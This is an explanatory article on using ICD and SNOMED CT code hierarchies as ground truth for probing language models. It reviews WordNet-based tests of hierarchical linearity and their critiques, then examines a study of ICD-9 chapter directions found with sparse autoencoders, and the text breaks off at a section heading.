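# Medical Code Hierarchies (ICD and SNOMED CT) as Ground Truth for Probing Language Models

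## Clinical code systems and why researchers probe with them

Clinical code systems are standard lists of diseases, injuries and other health matters, each with an identifier. The two best known are the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which statisticians, hospitals and insurers use to count cases, and SNOMED CT, a much larger vocabulary that clinicians use to record what they find in a patient. Both are hierarchies that run from about twenty broad headings down to many thousands of specific entries, and medical experts decided where each entry belongs.

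Researchers also use these hierarchies to study language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers. Some researchers argue that concepts correspond to directions in the space those numbers describe, and that "kind of" relations between concepts appear there as simple geometry. Testing this claim, called hierarchical linearity, requires a hierarchy from outside the model to compare with the geometry. Medical hierarchies look like good candidates, although their makers built them for other purposes, which shaped how they are organized.

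### ICD, a system for counting

ICD grew out of mortality statistics. The International Statistical Institute adopted the first edition, the International List of Causes of Death, in 1893, and the World Health Organization (WHO) took charge of it in 1948, according to WHO's *ICD-11 Revision*. Since 1900, revisions have come about once a decade, except for a twenty-year gap between the ninth and tenth, according to CDC's *International Classification of Diseases (ICD)*. The latest version, ICD-11, took effect on January 1, 2022. By then, the codes had long been used for more than death certificates. WHO's *International Statistical Classification of Diseases and Related Health Problems (ICD)* lists payment systems, service planning, and the administration of quality and safety among the uses of the coded data.

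ICD is a classification in the strict sense, with exactly one category for each case at each level, because an accurate count must include every case once. The counts for the categories in a block therefore add up to the block's total, and the block totals add up to the chapter's. (A patient with three diseases gets three codes, but each disease has one place.) *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (Yuan, Shing and colleagues, 2025) describes the main list of the American version as a tree of codes joined by parent-child links, where codes with the same parent are siblings and codes with the same grandparent are cousins.

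That American version is ICD-10-CM, a "clinical modification" of the tenth revision with much finer detail than the international edition. Other countries have their own adaptations. In ICD-10-CM, only the leaves of the tree, the codes with nothing below them, are valid for billing. Yuan and colleagues put their number at about 72,000. HCC Buddy's vendor page *FY2027 ICD-10-CM* lists a newer count of 74,879, effective October 1, 2026.

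A broken thigh bone shows the levels. The code S72.001A is the example in Thukral, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models*, and its path from the top of ICD-10-CM, with every step filled in, looks like this:

| Level | Code | Title |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter | XIX (S00–T88) | Injury, poisoning and certain other consequences of external causes |
| Block | S70–S79 | Injuries to the hip and thigh |
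| Category | S72 | Fracture of femur |
| Subcategory | S72.0 | Fracture of head and neck of femur |
| Subcategory | S72.00 | Fracture of unspecified part of neck of femur |
| Subcategory | S72.001 | Fracture of unspecified part of neck of right femur |
| Billable code | S72.001A | The same, initial encounter for closed fracture |

The steps down to S72.0 narrow the kind of injury, and the later ones add the side of the body and then the stage of care. If the patient comes back for routine follow-up while the bone heals normally, the last character changes from A to D. The same fracture now has a different code because a hospital needs to tell the two visits apart.

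The characters of the code also show most of its path through the hierarchy. A model can group S72.001A and S72.002A by their shared first characters, without using any information about anatomy. Researchers who give a model the codes themselves have to account for this lexical shortcut.

### SNOMED CT, a system for recording

SNOMED CT is a clinical terminology made up of concepts. Each concept is a single clinical meaning with a numeric identifier, whose digits don't encode the meaning. Names are separate from the identifier. *Semantic Relations* (Resnick, Hitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of concept 22298006, whose full name is "myocardial infarction (disorder)" and whose synonyms include "heart attack" and "MI".

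SNOMED CT concepts are connected by two kinds of link. An is-a link means that every instance of one concept is also an instance of another. In an example from SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Basics*, viral pneumonia is a pneumonia, and pneumonia is an infectious disease of lung. An attribute link records another property of a concept, such as viral pneumonia's causative agent (a virus) or its finding site (lung tissue). Resnick and colleagues count more than 50 such attributes and 19 top-level hierarchies, including clinical findings, procedures and body structures. Software infers many of the is-a links from the attributes.

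A SNOMED CT concept can have more than one parent. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Logical Model* calls the resulting structure a polyhierarchy, and this is the clearest structural difference from ICD. Multiple parents suit a system that nobody uses directly for counting cases. A doctor who records a viral pneumonia wants later searches for either lung disease or viral disease to find the patient.

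SNOMED International publishes a new edition of SNOMED CT every month. The current one, the November 2026 edition, came out on October 30, according to the US National Library of Medicine's download page, *SNOMED CT International Edition* (2026). The most recent detailed count is for the December 2025 edition, which has over 378,000 concepts, 1.39 million names and other descriptions, and 1.33 million links, according to *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* (Lee, Minshall and Lau, 2026). Each edition comes with a map to ICD-10, which a health service can use to convert SNOMED CT records when it needs statistics. The release notes, SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026), give the map's purpose as "epidemiological, statistical and administrative reporting".

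In SNOMED CT, fracture of femur is a fracture of bone, which is a disease, which is a clinical finding, which falls under the root, "SNOMED CT Concept". The full release has further concepts between some of these, such as fracture of lower limb. Fracture of femur also has other paths to the root, because a fracture is also a disorder of the body part where it occurs. *Terminology binding with SNOMED CT to bridge differences in information structures* gives the similar example of a broken humerus, which is both a fracture and a disorder of the upper arm. ICD-10-CM puts both facts on a single path, with the thigh in the block title and the fracture in the title of the category below it.

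### Internal vectors, linear probes and ground truth

A language model splits text into pieces, roughly words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every piece has a vector, usually of several thousand numbers. The later layers compute from these vectors, so the vectors must contain, in some form, whatever information the model has extracted from a hospital note by that point. A researcher can study the vector at the end of the note or the average of the vectors across the whole note.

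A linear probe is a simple way to test what information such a vector contains. To classify whether a note concerns an injury, for example, the probe multiplies each number in the vector x by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. If the total, w · x + b, is above zero, the note is classified as concerning an injury. The researcher fits the weights on some notes and tests them on others, without changing the language model. The probe is kept simple because a more powerful classifier could infer the diagnosis from scattered hints, whereas a weighted sum works only if the model already represents the information along some direction. An even simpler method finds the direction without any fitting, by subtracting the average vector of notes outside a category from the average of those inside it. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) builds on this method, using the 17 disease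 chapters of the older ICD-9-CM as its categories.

Tests of hierarchy find a direction for each category and then compare a parent concept's direction with its child's. One prediction, called hierarchical orthogonality, is that the difference between the two is perpendicular to the parent's direction.

All of these tests need an answer key. The label hierarchy is the human-made hierarchy that supplies it, and treating it as ground truth means counting every disagreement as the model's error. This is harmless when the labels are beyond dispute. But a classification may file a disease in one chapter for administrative reasons, while the model's vectors place it among the diseases it resembles medically. The probe's score then drops, and the researcher cannot tell from the score whether the model lacks the concept or only differs from the classification.

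### Why researchers choose clinical codes

Clinical code systems appeal to researchers partly because general sources are a poor test of medical language. In *Use of SNOMED CT in Large Language Models*, Chang and Sung (2024) note that developers often train and test models on Wikipedia and WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English words, which makes it hard to judge how the models handle biomedical text. They reviewed 37 studies from 2018 to 2023 that combined SNOMED CT with language models. In 28 of them, the researchers fed SNOMED CT content into the model's input, mostly as extra training text. Chang and Sung had also planned a category for studies that use such a knowledge source to interpret what a model has learned, but they dropped it because no study fit. Using these hierarchies to look inside models is therefore quite new.

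Experts also maintain the systems. For the July 2026 edition of SNOMED CT, editors reviewed more than 100 concepts that involve ethanol, added about 400 for chromosome bands, and continued to rework the hierarchy of epileptic seizures to match the terms of the International League Against Epilepsy. Few label sets in machine learning get this sort of attention. But the editors also find much to correct. According to Lee and colleagues, the December 2025 edition contained 38,888 concepts that editors had retired as duplicates and 32,800 retired as ambiguous.

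The hierarchies are also deep. The fracture above is at the seventh level of ICD-10-CM, counting the chapter as the first, so a researcher can check whether a model's geometry holds for fine distinctions as well as broad ones. Some evidence suggests that the levels carry clinical information. Thukral and colleagues trained models on patients' sequences of diagnosis codes, with and without the ICD hierarchy as an added input, to predict events such as readmission within 30 days. Adding the hierarchy helped significantly in 26 of 28 comparisons. However, the most useful level varied with the task and the type of model, and a grouping can improve prediction even if it doesn't correctly describe which diseases are kinds of which others.

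Perhaps the strongest attraction of clinical codes is that so much text is already labeled with them. Hospitals employ coders who read each patient's record and assign codes. MIMIC, a large collection of these coded records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, is de-identified and open to researchers who complete the required training. *Improving ICD coding using Chapter based Named Entities and Attentional Models* (2024) reports that MIMIC-III covers 58,976 admissions with about 9,000 different ICD-9 codes. *ShifaMind* (2026) used 113,918 admissions from the later MIMIC-IV, each with a discharge note and at least one of 50 common ICD-10 codes. Paying doctors to label that many notes for a probing experiment would be too expensive, and Yuan and colleagues obtained only 207 notes that two experts had coded and reconciled.

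### Four doubts about the labels

Coding rules and billing affect almost every coded record. Coders must follow rules rather than simply write down what the doctor believes. The American rules for fiscal year 2027, in CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), fill 121 pages, and some determine where a condition is classified. For instance, if a patient has heart failure and high blood pressure, coders must presume that the high blood pressure caused the heart failure unless the record makes clear that it did not. Payment also depends on the codes, so a hospital has a reason to prefer some accurate codes over others.

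A second doubt concerns residual categories, because it is far from obvious which direction in a model's vectors should match "other". ICD must place every case, so it has many categories for conditions without a code of their own, such as "Other specified cardiac arrhythmias" (I49.8). These conditions share the parent category's features, but mainly the lack of a specific code separates them from their siblings. The contents of such categories also change. The 2027 update subdivided I49.8, according to Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide*.

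SNOMED CT has few of those problems, but its concepts can have more than one parent. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT as a Health Terminology* shows hemorrhage of digestive system under both "bleeding" and "disorder of digestive system". A test that allows only one parent per child has to drop one of these, and the result may depend on which one is dropped.

Finally, code systems change between versions. The CDC warns that a new revision of ICD usually causes major disruptions in mortality statistics over time. Some of these disruptions occur because diseases move between chapters, as when ICD-11 moved stroke out of the chapter on the circulatory system. A model's training text mixes material from several versions, and when two versions classify a disease differently, they cannot both be the ground truth for it.

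### Hierarchy, assigned codes and groupings

Papers often use the term "ICD labels" for three different things. One is the hierarchy itself, the published list in which S72 sits under S70–S79. A researcher can test a model against it using only disease names, without patient data. An error in the hierarchy would be a bad link, such as a child that is not a kind of its parent.

The codes assigned to patients are coders' judgements about particular hospital stays, and they can fail as labels even where the hierarchy is flawless, because the text the model reads may not contain the evidence for them. *ShifaMind* dropped three frequent codes, two for the place where an injury occurred and one for contact with COVID-19, because discharge notes seldom gave reliable evidence for them. Early models scored close to zero on these codes. Yuan and colleagues object more broadly that the codes in MIMIC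 cover a patient's entire stay, across all departments, while the notes cover only part of it. Stays in MIMIC-III also have 11 codes on average and as many as 39, so a study that wants one label per note must pick one, usually the principal diagnosis, which coding rules define as the main reason for the stay.

Researchers group codes to get a manageable number of labels. Some groupings follow the official hierarchy, as when a study replaces each code with its chapter, but others do not. One of Thukral and colleagues' two models shortens the code S72.001A to S72, S7 and S, and uses these prefixes as levels of the hierarchy. This method doesn't need the official list, and it works well for this fracture because S7 covers the same codes as the official block S70–S79. Some other prefixes don't match the official groupings. I2 combines two blocks, ischemic heart disease and disease of the lung's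 circulation, and D covers part of the chapter on tumors and the whole chapter on diseases of the blood. If a probe fails to find a single direction for "D", the failure reflects how the codes were assigned to letters.

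## The WordNet tests of linear hierarchy and what they require of labels

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, proposed the test of hierarchical linearity that later studies have built on and disputed. They took their label hierarchy from WordNet, where a dog is a mammal and a mammal is an animal. Few people would argue with such links, so the experiments show how the test behaves when the labels are almost certainly correct. Clinical codes are a harder case, and whether they can replace WordNet depends on which of WordNet's properties the test requires.

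### Concept vectors from output words

For a given text x, the last layer of a language model produces a vector λ(x). The model also has a fixed output vector γ(y) for every token y (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and the probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)). Park and colleagues use the output vectors, so their test needs only the vocabulary as input, not sentences or hospital notes.

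Angles between the raw output vectors mean little. Anyone can multiply all of them by an invertible matrix and make the opposite change to λ(x), and the model's predictions stay the same while the angles change. Park and colleagues want a matrix that puts concepts at right angles if they can vary independently, such as the sex of a person and the language of a word. In practice they use whitening:

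g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − γ̄)

Here γ̄ is the average output vector, and the covariance matrix Cov(γ) describes how the output vectors spread around it. Whitening moves the average to zero, then stretches or squeezes the space until the vocabulary spreads equally in every direction. With centering alone, the same WordNet nouns do not show the right angles that the theory predicts.

Next comes the concept vector. For a concept w, the researchers collect the set Y(w) of tokens that name w or something below it. For mammal, the set includes "dog", "cats" and "Tiger". One concept counts as below another when its set is a subset of the other's. From the members' vectors they compute the average E(g_w) and the covariance Cov(g_w), and then:

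d_w = Cov(g_w)† E(g_w), rescaled to length 1

ℓ(w) = (d_w · E(g_w)) d_w

The dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, which is used in place of dividing by the matrix. It gives more weight to directions in which the members vary less. The second line sets the length of ℓ(w) to the members' average projection onto the resulting direction. The result resembles the plain average of the member words but fits new members more consistently.

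To see why right angles should appear, consider adding ℓ(animal) to the vector of a text. The score of each token y then rises by ℓ(animal) · g(y). If "dog" gained more than "eagle", the addition would push the model toward mammals as well as toward animals, so ℓ(animal) would mix two concepts. A clean animal vector must give every animal word the same boost and every other word none. It can therefore have no component along anything that distinguishes one animal from another, and the refinement vector ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal) is just such a distinction. Hence the prediction of hierarchical orthogonality:

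ℓ(parent) · (ℓ(child) − ℓ(parent)) = 0

Suppose the space has three dimensions, with ℓ(animal) = (4, 0, 0), ℓ(mammal) = (4, 3, 0) and ℓ(bird) = (4, 0, 3). The refinement vectors are (0, 3, 0) for mammal and (0, 0, 3) for bird, and both have a dot product of 0 with the animal vector. The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. For the mammal and bird vectors it is 16/25 = 0.64, because both contain the animal vector. If ℓ(mammal) were (3, 3, 0) instead, its refinement vector would be (−1, 3, 0). Its dot product with the animal vector would be −4 and the cosine about −0.32, so a step from animal to mammal would make the output less animal-like.

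### Results and controls on WordNet

Park and colleagues ran the test on 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts in Gemma-2B, a Google model with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and vectors of 2,048 numbers. They repeated the noun test in Meta's LLaMA-3-8B with similar results. To check that concept vectors exist, they fitted each one on 70% of its member words and projected the other 30% onto it. The held-out members scored close to 1, the score of a perfect member, and random words scored close to 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out members also scored about 0.

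Adding the difference between two parent vectors also had roughly the expected effect on the model's output scores. On average, adding the plant-to-animal difference raised the log-odds of an animal word over a plant word by 5.1 and changed the log-odds of a reptile word over a mammal word by only −0.06. The second figure had a standard deviation of 1.2, so the log-odds did change for many individual reptile–mammal pairs.

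The cosine between the parent vector and the refinement vector was close to 0 across the hierarchy, as hierarchical orthogonality predicts. How much this result means depends on the controls. With a randomly chosen parent, the cosine was far from 0, but geometry alone can produce that difference. Unrelated vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If the child and the random parent are perpendicular and equally long, subtracting the parent from the child gives a vector whose cosine with the parent is −0.71, whatever the words mean.

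The shuffled control was more revealing. With the vectors shuffled among the words, "mammal" stood for an arbitrary handful of vectors, and yet the cosine stayed near 0. The cause is set inclusion. Take concept vectors to be plain averages, and suppose that a parent has N member words, that the child's words are among them, and that all the word vectors are perpendicular with squared length s. Then:

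ℓ(child) · ℓ(parent) = s/N

ℓ(parent) · ℓ(parent) = s/N

The two are equal, so the refinement vector is perpendicular to the parent for any nested categories at all.

Park and colleagues therefore repeated the test with each concept vector computed from a separately drawn 70% of its words, so that the child's sample was no longer a subset of the parent's. The real vectors still gave cosines near 0, but the shuffled ones fell to about −0.2. The same arithmetic predicts roughly similar values, −0.24 for a child with half of its parent's words and −0.10 for one with a tenth. Real animal words avoid the drop because they have something in common, so a 70% sample has nearly the same average as the full set. This control, which tests whether the members of a category share anything, provides the paper's best evidence that the geometry reflects meaning.

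### Whether random categories pass too

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that the orthogonality results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. They ran Park and colleagues' code on new word lists. Five nonsense categories, each containing about a hundred unrelated objects, showed the same right angles as the animal hierarchy. They also found these right angles in the original animal categories after replacing Gemma's output vectors with random, untrained ones. They expected opposites such as joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, but in a list of emotions the two were perpendicular.

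Their explanation starts with whitening, which makes the output vectors more nearly perpendicular to one another. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make the vectors exactly perpendicular. Gemma has far fewer dimensions than tokens, but random vectors in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular anyway. In n dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is about 0.02 for n = 2,048.

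Golechha and colleagues illustrate the point with six tokens, a to f, whose vectors are perpendicular. They declare a, b and c to be "bleggs" and a alone to be a "lant". In the three coordinates that matter, the average of the bleggs is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and the lant is (1, 0, 0). The refinement vector is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), and its dot product with the blegg vector is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. The made-up hierarchy passes. (The critics add the three vectors where they need to average them. With the sum, the dot product is −2.)

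The critique is convincing against the plots it reproduces, because Park and colleagues made their animal figures from all the member words, and any nested categories would produce similar figures. It is less convincing against the test with 70% samples, where shuffled vectors miss by about −0.2, or nine times the standard deviation for random directions. I would not put much weight on joy and sadness either.

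Both are emotions. In Park and colleagues' theory, two children of one parent share the parent's vector, so the children's vectors don't have to point in opposite directions.

The critique applies to clinical codes because ICD's chapters, blocks and categories are nested sets by construction. A test that uses all the members of each would yield right angles even if diseases had been assigned to chapters at random, so only a version that breaks the nesting can provide evidence about medicine.

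### Word co-occurrence as the source of the geometry

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, accept that the geometry is real but trace it to a simple cause: words for related things appear near each other in text. For each pair of words, they compare the probability P_ij of finding both close together in Wikipedia, within a window of 16 words, with the product P_i P_j that chance would give:

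M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

M is 0 for words that co-occur only as often as chance predicts, and it can reach 2. Its average falls with the number of steps d between two words in WordNet, roughly as 1.97 e^(−1.24d). That gives about 0.57 for a parent and child, 0.17 for two siblings and 0.05 for words three steps apart.

Word2vec, a much simpler method than a language model, in effect gives words vectors whose dot products approximate M. Nava and Wyart prove that if M depends only on the distance between words in a regular tree, and decreases as that distance grows, the main directions of variation among these vectors follow the tree from coarse to fine. In their example of organisms, one direction separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. This happens because the tree is symmetric. Birds and fish are equally far from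 every plant, so the contrast between them cancels out beyond the animal branch and cannot mix with the contrast between plants and animals. The researchers found the same pattern in actual word2vec vectors and in Gemma's output vectors, across many subtrees of WordNet.

They then ran Park and colleagues' parent-child test, with the 70% samples, on vectors built from the fitted formula, with no language model involved. The cosines clustered near 0, as they do in Gemma, and moved well away from 0 when random parents were substituted. The right angles were only approximate, even though the formula contains no noise.

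The WordNet result is therefore poor evidence that a language model has a special mechanism for hierarchies. The match with WordNet is real, but a match with ICD or SNOMED CT would be harder to interpret, because medical words occur together for many reasons besides being kinds of the same thing. A disease appears in text with its complications, its usual treatment and the specialists who treat it. So a chapter that groups diseases by specialty could fit the geometry well even if its is-a links were poor, and a sound is-a link between two disorders that doctors seldom discuss together could fit badly.

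### Linear Hierarchical Encoding

Park and colleagues' test covers only concepts with one-token names, which excludes most diagnoses, and it examines only the model's output layer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) introduces Linear Hierarchical Encoding (LHE) to cover longer names and inner layers. The paper applies LHE to two of Meta's Llama models and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

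With the prompt "Tokyo is part of", the method works like this:

1. Take the child's vector s at the last token of "Tokyo" in an earlier layer (layer 12 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B). Take the parent's vector o, averaged over the tokens of "Japan", in a later layer (layer 21).
2. Approximate the model's own computation from s to o by a linear map, o ≈ W s + b. The matrix W comes from eight examples. For each one, the researchers measure how every number in o responds to a tiny change in every number in s, and they average the results.
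3. Run the map backward. For each child of a parent c, W†(o − b) estimates the kind of child vector that leads to c. The average of these estimates, rescaled to length 1, is the parent's direction v(c). The pseudo-inverse W† keeps only the strongest components of the map, 160 of them in Llama 3.1 8B.

Sakata and colleagues fit a separate map for each subject area and level and test it on other branches of the hierarchy. For locations, they fit the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and test them on Asia and Africa.

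The WordNet tests use two scores. Accuracy is the share of children whose vector has its largest dot product with the correct parent's direction. Causality measures whether the directions affect the model's output. For example, to make the model place Paris in Germany, the researchers subtract v(France) from the vector of "Paris" and add v(Germany) at every layer. The edit succeeds if the model then gives Germany a higher probability than France.

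On Llama 3.1 8B, LHE reached an average accuracy of 0.75 and a causality of 0.56. A standard linear classifier, the support vector machine, reached 0.55 and 0.35. The ranges across the four models, on examples common to all of them, differ widely by subject:

| Subject | Accuracy | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.70–0.77 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Persons | 0.85–0.92 | 0.25–0.69 |
| Organizations | 0.90–0.98 | 0.46–0.75 |
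| Organisms | 0.75–0.90 | 0.12–0.65 |
| Research topics | 0.53–0.69 | 0.12–0.19 |

Of the five subjects, research topics look most like ICD, because both consist of abstract categories created for filing things. The topics come from OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly papers. The models' vectors contain enough information to recover the parent topic more than half the time, but editing the vectors along the same directions rarely changes the answer. A probe on ICD chapters could likewise score well by detecting information that the model hardly uses.

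The causality score is also lenient because it only requires the new parent to rank above the old one. In a related test on Llama 3.1 8B that ranked all the answer choices, the new parent came first in 31% of cases, up from 1% before the edit.

Sakata and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, random directions of the same length gave a causality of 0.0014 on Llama 3.1 8B, against 0.56 for LHE, so the size of the edit does not explain the effect. In the second, they shuffled the correct answers among the test children, and accuracy across the four models fell from 0.74–0.84 to below 0.02. The shuffling result rules out a probe that only tells lower levels from higher ones, but not much more. They fitted the maps on correct pairs and then gave every test child a wrong parent, so a good probe was bound to fail. A stricter control would build the directions from made-up categories to measure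 how well an arbitrary grouping can score. That matters for clinical codes because some of their groupings may be close to arbitrary to the model.

Before these experiments, Sakata and colleagues removed every child whose parent the model failed to pick in a multiple-choice question. At the most specific level of locations, 74% to 90% of the entries remained, depending on the model. Only 29% to 44% of research topics remained, so the weak causal results for research topics come from those that the models had already placed correctly.

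One further experiment comes closer to testing a hierarchy rather than a set of separate categories. The researchers edited only a place's direct parent, then asked the model about the place's more distant ancestors. After an edit moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, Llama 3.1 8B also preferred Northern Africa to Western Asia, and Africa to Asia. Across all subjects and levels, 30% to 45% of the answers that should have changed did, depending on the model.

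LHE addresses the high-dimensional objection fairly well, at least for its own claims, because random directions almost never change the answer, even though they are nearly perpendicular to everything. But LHE does not measure the angle between a parent vector and a refinement vector, so it does not show whether hierarchical orthogonality holds in the inner layers. LHE is also compatible with Nava and Wyart's account, which concerns where the directions come from, since a model could well use directions that arise from co-occurrence.

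### What the tests need from labels

A low score counts against a model only if the labels meet several conditions, most of which WordNet's animals meet with little trouble.

Every member of a child category must also be a member of the parent. ICD codes always nest, but a child code does not always describe a kind of its parent. For example, the follow-up code S72.001D sits below "Fracture of femur", but a follow-up visit is not a kind of fracture. Categories created by a coding rule may also fail this requirement, as may diseases that change chapter between versions.

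A category's members must also share something that sets them apart, because this distinguishes real categories from shuffled ones in the test with 70% samples. Residual categories such as "Other specified cardiac arrhythmias" are the obvious problem, but groupings by the first character of a code can also fail this requirement.

Names cause a more practical problem. Park and colleagues require single-token names, and Nava and Wyart also drop ambiguous words, which left them with 11,735 concepts. Few diagnoses would pass either filter. LHE accepts a title like "Fracture of unspecified part of neck of right femur", but most of those words also appear in the title one level up. A probe on ICD-10-CM or SNOMED CT names can therefore often find the parent by matching words, which wouldn't work for "dog" and "mammal". Sakata and colleagues' data already has this problem, since it includes The New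 York Times Company as an organization whose top category is "company".

The model must have learned each parent-child link, which is doubtful for rare disorders in SNOMED CT and for the finest subdivisions of ICD-10-CM. A multiple-choice filter like the one in LHE would remove unknown links, but it could also remove links on which the classification and medicine disagree. If a classification files a disease in an unexpected chapter for administrative reasons, a model with good medical knowledge may choose the medically sensible parent and fail the question. The score on the remaining links would then make the labels look better than they are.

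Finally, all three studies give each child one parent. Where WordNet lists several, Park and colleagues use one of them, and Nava and Wyart keep the one that places the word deepest in the tree. Sakata and colleagues use only hierarchies in which each child has a single parent. ICD gives each code one parent by design, but a SNOMED CT concept can have several.

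## ICD-9 chapters as labels for directions in eleven models

In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues looked for representations of the 17 disease chapters of ICD-9-CM in eleven open language models. They started from hospital discharge notes, rather than words such as "dog" as in the WordNet tests. They tested whether the models' vectors separate the chapters and whether the directions they found affect the models' answers.

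### One chapter per note

The notes come from MIMIC-IV. Removing duplicates and capping each chapter at 1,000 notes left 8,617. The researchers used half to find directions and choose settings, and the other half to measure results. For models of 27 billion parameters or more, they used a subset of 4,334 notes. Five of the models are from the Qwen family and six are from Google's Gemma family. They have 4 to 30 billion parameters, and three had extra medical training.

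Each note has one label, the chapter of its primary code. Vaidyanathan and colleagues kept only the primary code because a stay's full list often includes codes copied from earlier stays or added for billing. They chose chapters because they doubted that a model's vectors could separate ICD's finest codes. The probe in *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026) uses even broader labels, with seven diagnosis categories.

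Keeping only the primary code probably removes most copied entries. The US federal coding rules of the time, CMS and NCHS's *ICD-9-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2011), note that some doctors list resolved conditions from earlier stays, and such a condition is unlikely to be the main reason for the new stay. Keeping only the primary code is less effective against the influence of billing, because all the diagnosis codes, including the first, are those for which the hospital billed the patient, according to MIMIC's *diagnoses_icd* documentation.

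Rules also determine which code comes first. In MIMIC, coders must list the infectious agent first and sepsis second for a patient with sepsis. The ICD-9-CM code for sepsis, 995.91, belongs to the chapter on injury and poisoning, so the order of the codes puts the note under infections. If two diagnoses explain an admission equally well, CMS and NCHS usually let the coder put either one first, so two nearly identical notes can end up in different chapters. When a complication of surgery causes the admission, the complication comes first. Many of these complications have codes from 996 to 999, which are also in the injury chapter, even if the note is entirely about the patient's heart.

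The study's list of chapters has a problem of its own. The table compares it with the official chapter for each code range:

| Title in the study | Codes in the study | Official title for those codes | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious and parasitic | 001–139 | Same | 487 |
| Neoplasms | 140–239 | Same | 892 |
| Endocrine, nutritional, metabolic | 240–279 | Same | 743 |
| Blood | 280–289 | Same | 312 |
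| Mental disorders | 290–319 | Same | 651 |
| Nervous system | 320–389 | Nervous system and sense organs | 568 |
| Sense organs | 390–459 | Circulatory system | 89 |
| Circulatory system | 460–519 | Respiratory system | 1,000 |
| Respiratory system | 520–579 | Digestive system | 1,000 |
| Digestive system | 580–629 | Genitourinary system | 897 |
| Genitourinary system | 630–679 | Pregnancy and childbirth | 734 |
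| Pregnancy and childbirth | 680–709 | Skin | 124 |
| Skin | 710–739 | Musculoskeletal system | 203 |
| Musculoskeletal system | 740–759 | Congenital anomalies | 456 |
| Congenital anomalies | 760–779 | Perinatal conditions | 78 |
| Perinatal conditions | 780–799 | Symptoms and ill-defined conditions | 198 |
| Symptoms and ill-defined conditions | 800–999 | Injury and poisoning | 785 |

The study splits the official chapter on the nervous system and sense organs in two. As a result, it pairs every later title with the next chapter's code range and leaves out the title for injury and poisoning. It probably grouped the notes by title rather than by code range, since 89 notes would be strangely few for circulatory disease in a large hospital but plausible for eyes and ears. It is unclear where the study counted injuries. The counts also add up to 9,217, not 8,617.

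Probes don't use the titles, so the mistake may have little effect on the separability results. It is more serious for the steering test, because the models' prompt includes the same list, with "Circulatory System" next to the codes for respiratory disease.

### From sparse features to a chapter direction

At each layer, the researchers average the vectors of all the tokens in a note to get one vector, h. They then apply a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate small network that rewrites h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

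h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b

A feature is one dictionary direction d_j with its strength z_j, and it "fires" when z_j is above zero. For Qwen3-8B, h has 4,096 numbers and the dictionary has 65,536 directions, of which at most 100 are active at once. Alibaba's Qwen Team describes these dictionaries in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). The SAE is trained only to reconstruct the model's vectors accurately, so researchers work out what each feature means afterwards, from the texts that make it fire.

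The direction for a chapter C is:

v_C = Σ_j (average z_j inside C − average z_j outside C) d_j

If a feature has an average strength of 3 in circulatory notes and 1 in all the others, the circulatory direction includes twice that feature's dictionary direction. Because the formula is linear, v_C also equals the average reconstructed note inside the chapter minus the average reconstructed note outside it. It therefore differs from a plain difference of averages only by what the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

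The choice of dictionary seems to matter little. The researchers trained a new dictionary on II-Medical-8B, a medical model in the Qwen family, and compared its chapter directions with those from the dictionary borrowed from Qwen3-8B. The 17 cosine similarities averaged 0.835, and the lowest was 0.784.

### How well the chapters separate

The study measures separability by AUC, the probability that a random note from a chapter scores higher than a random note from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. At the best layer, the best single feature reached 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen family and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma family. A full linear probe averaged 0.90 to 0.93 across the chapters in ten of the eleven models. Overfitting was slight. In Qwen3-8B-Base, AUC for single features fell from 0.885 to 0.877 on new notes when the data were split into halves that kept each patient's notes together.

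A single feature rarely comes this close to a full probe. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) compares the two on artificial data whose true features are known. Linear probes had an average F1 (a score that penalizes both misses and false alarms) of 0.974, while the best SAE had about 0.88. The weaker single features in Gemma may therefore be due more to the dictionaries, which have only 16,384 entries, than to the models.

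The paper gives average AUCs but none for individual chapters, so weak chapters could go unnoticed. The smallest chapter has 78 notes, which leaves only about 39 for evaluation.

A bigger concern is that the researchers kept the full text of the notes, including the section headed "Discharge Diagnosis", so a probe may succeed through the words in that section. AUC is also near its maximum in the earliest layers, where a token's vector still mostly reflects the token itself, which fits a lexical shortcut. Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the flat profile across layers as a sign of a reusable circuit that runs through the network, but an average over words like "stent" and "angina" would also identify a circulatory note at any depth. The paper doesn't report results for a classifier that only counts words, which would show how much of the 0.90 needs a language model.

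### Whole notes and bare names

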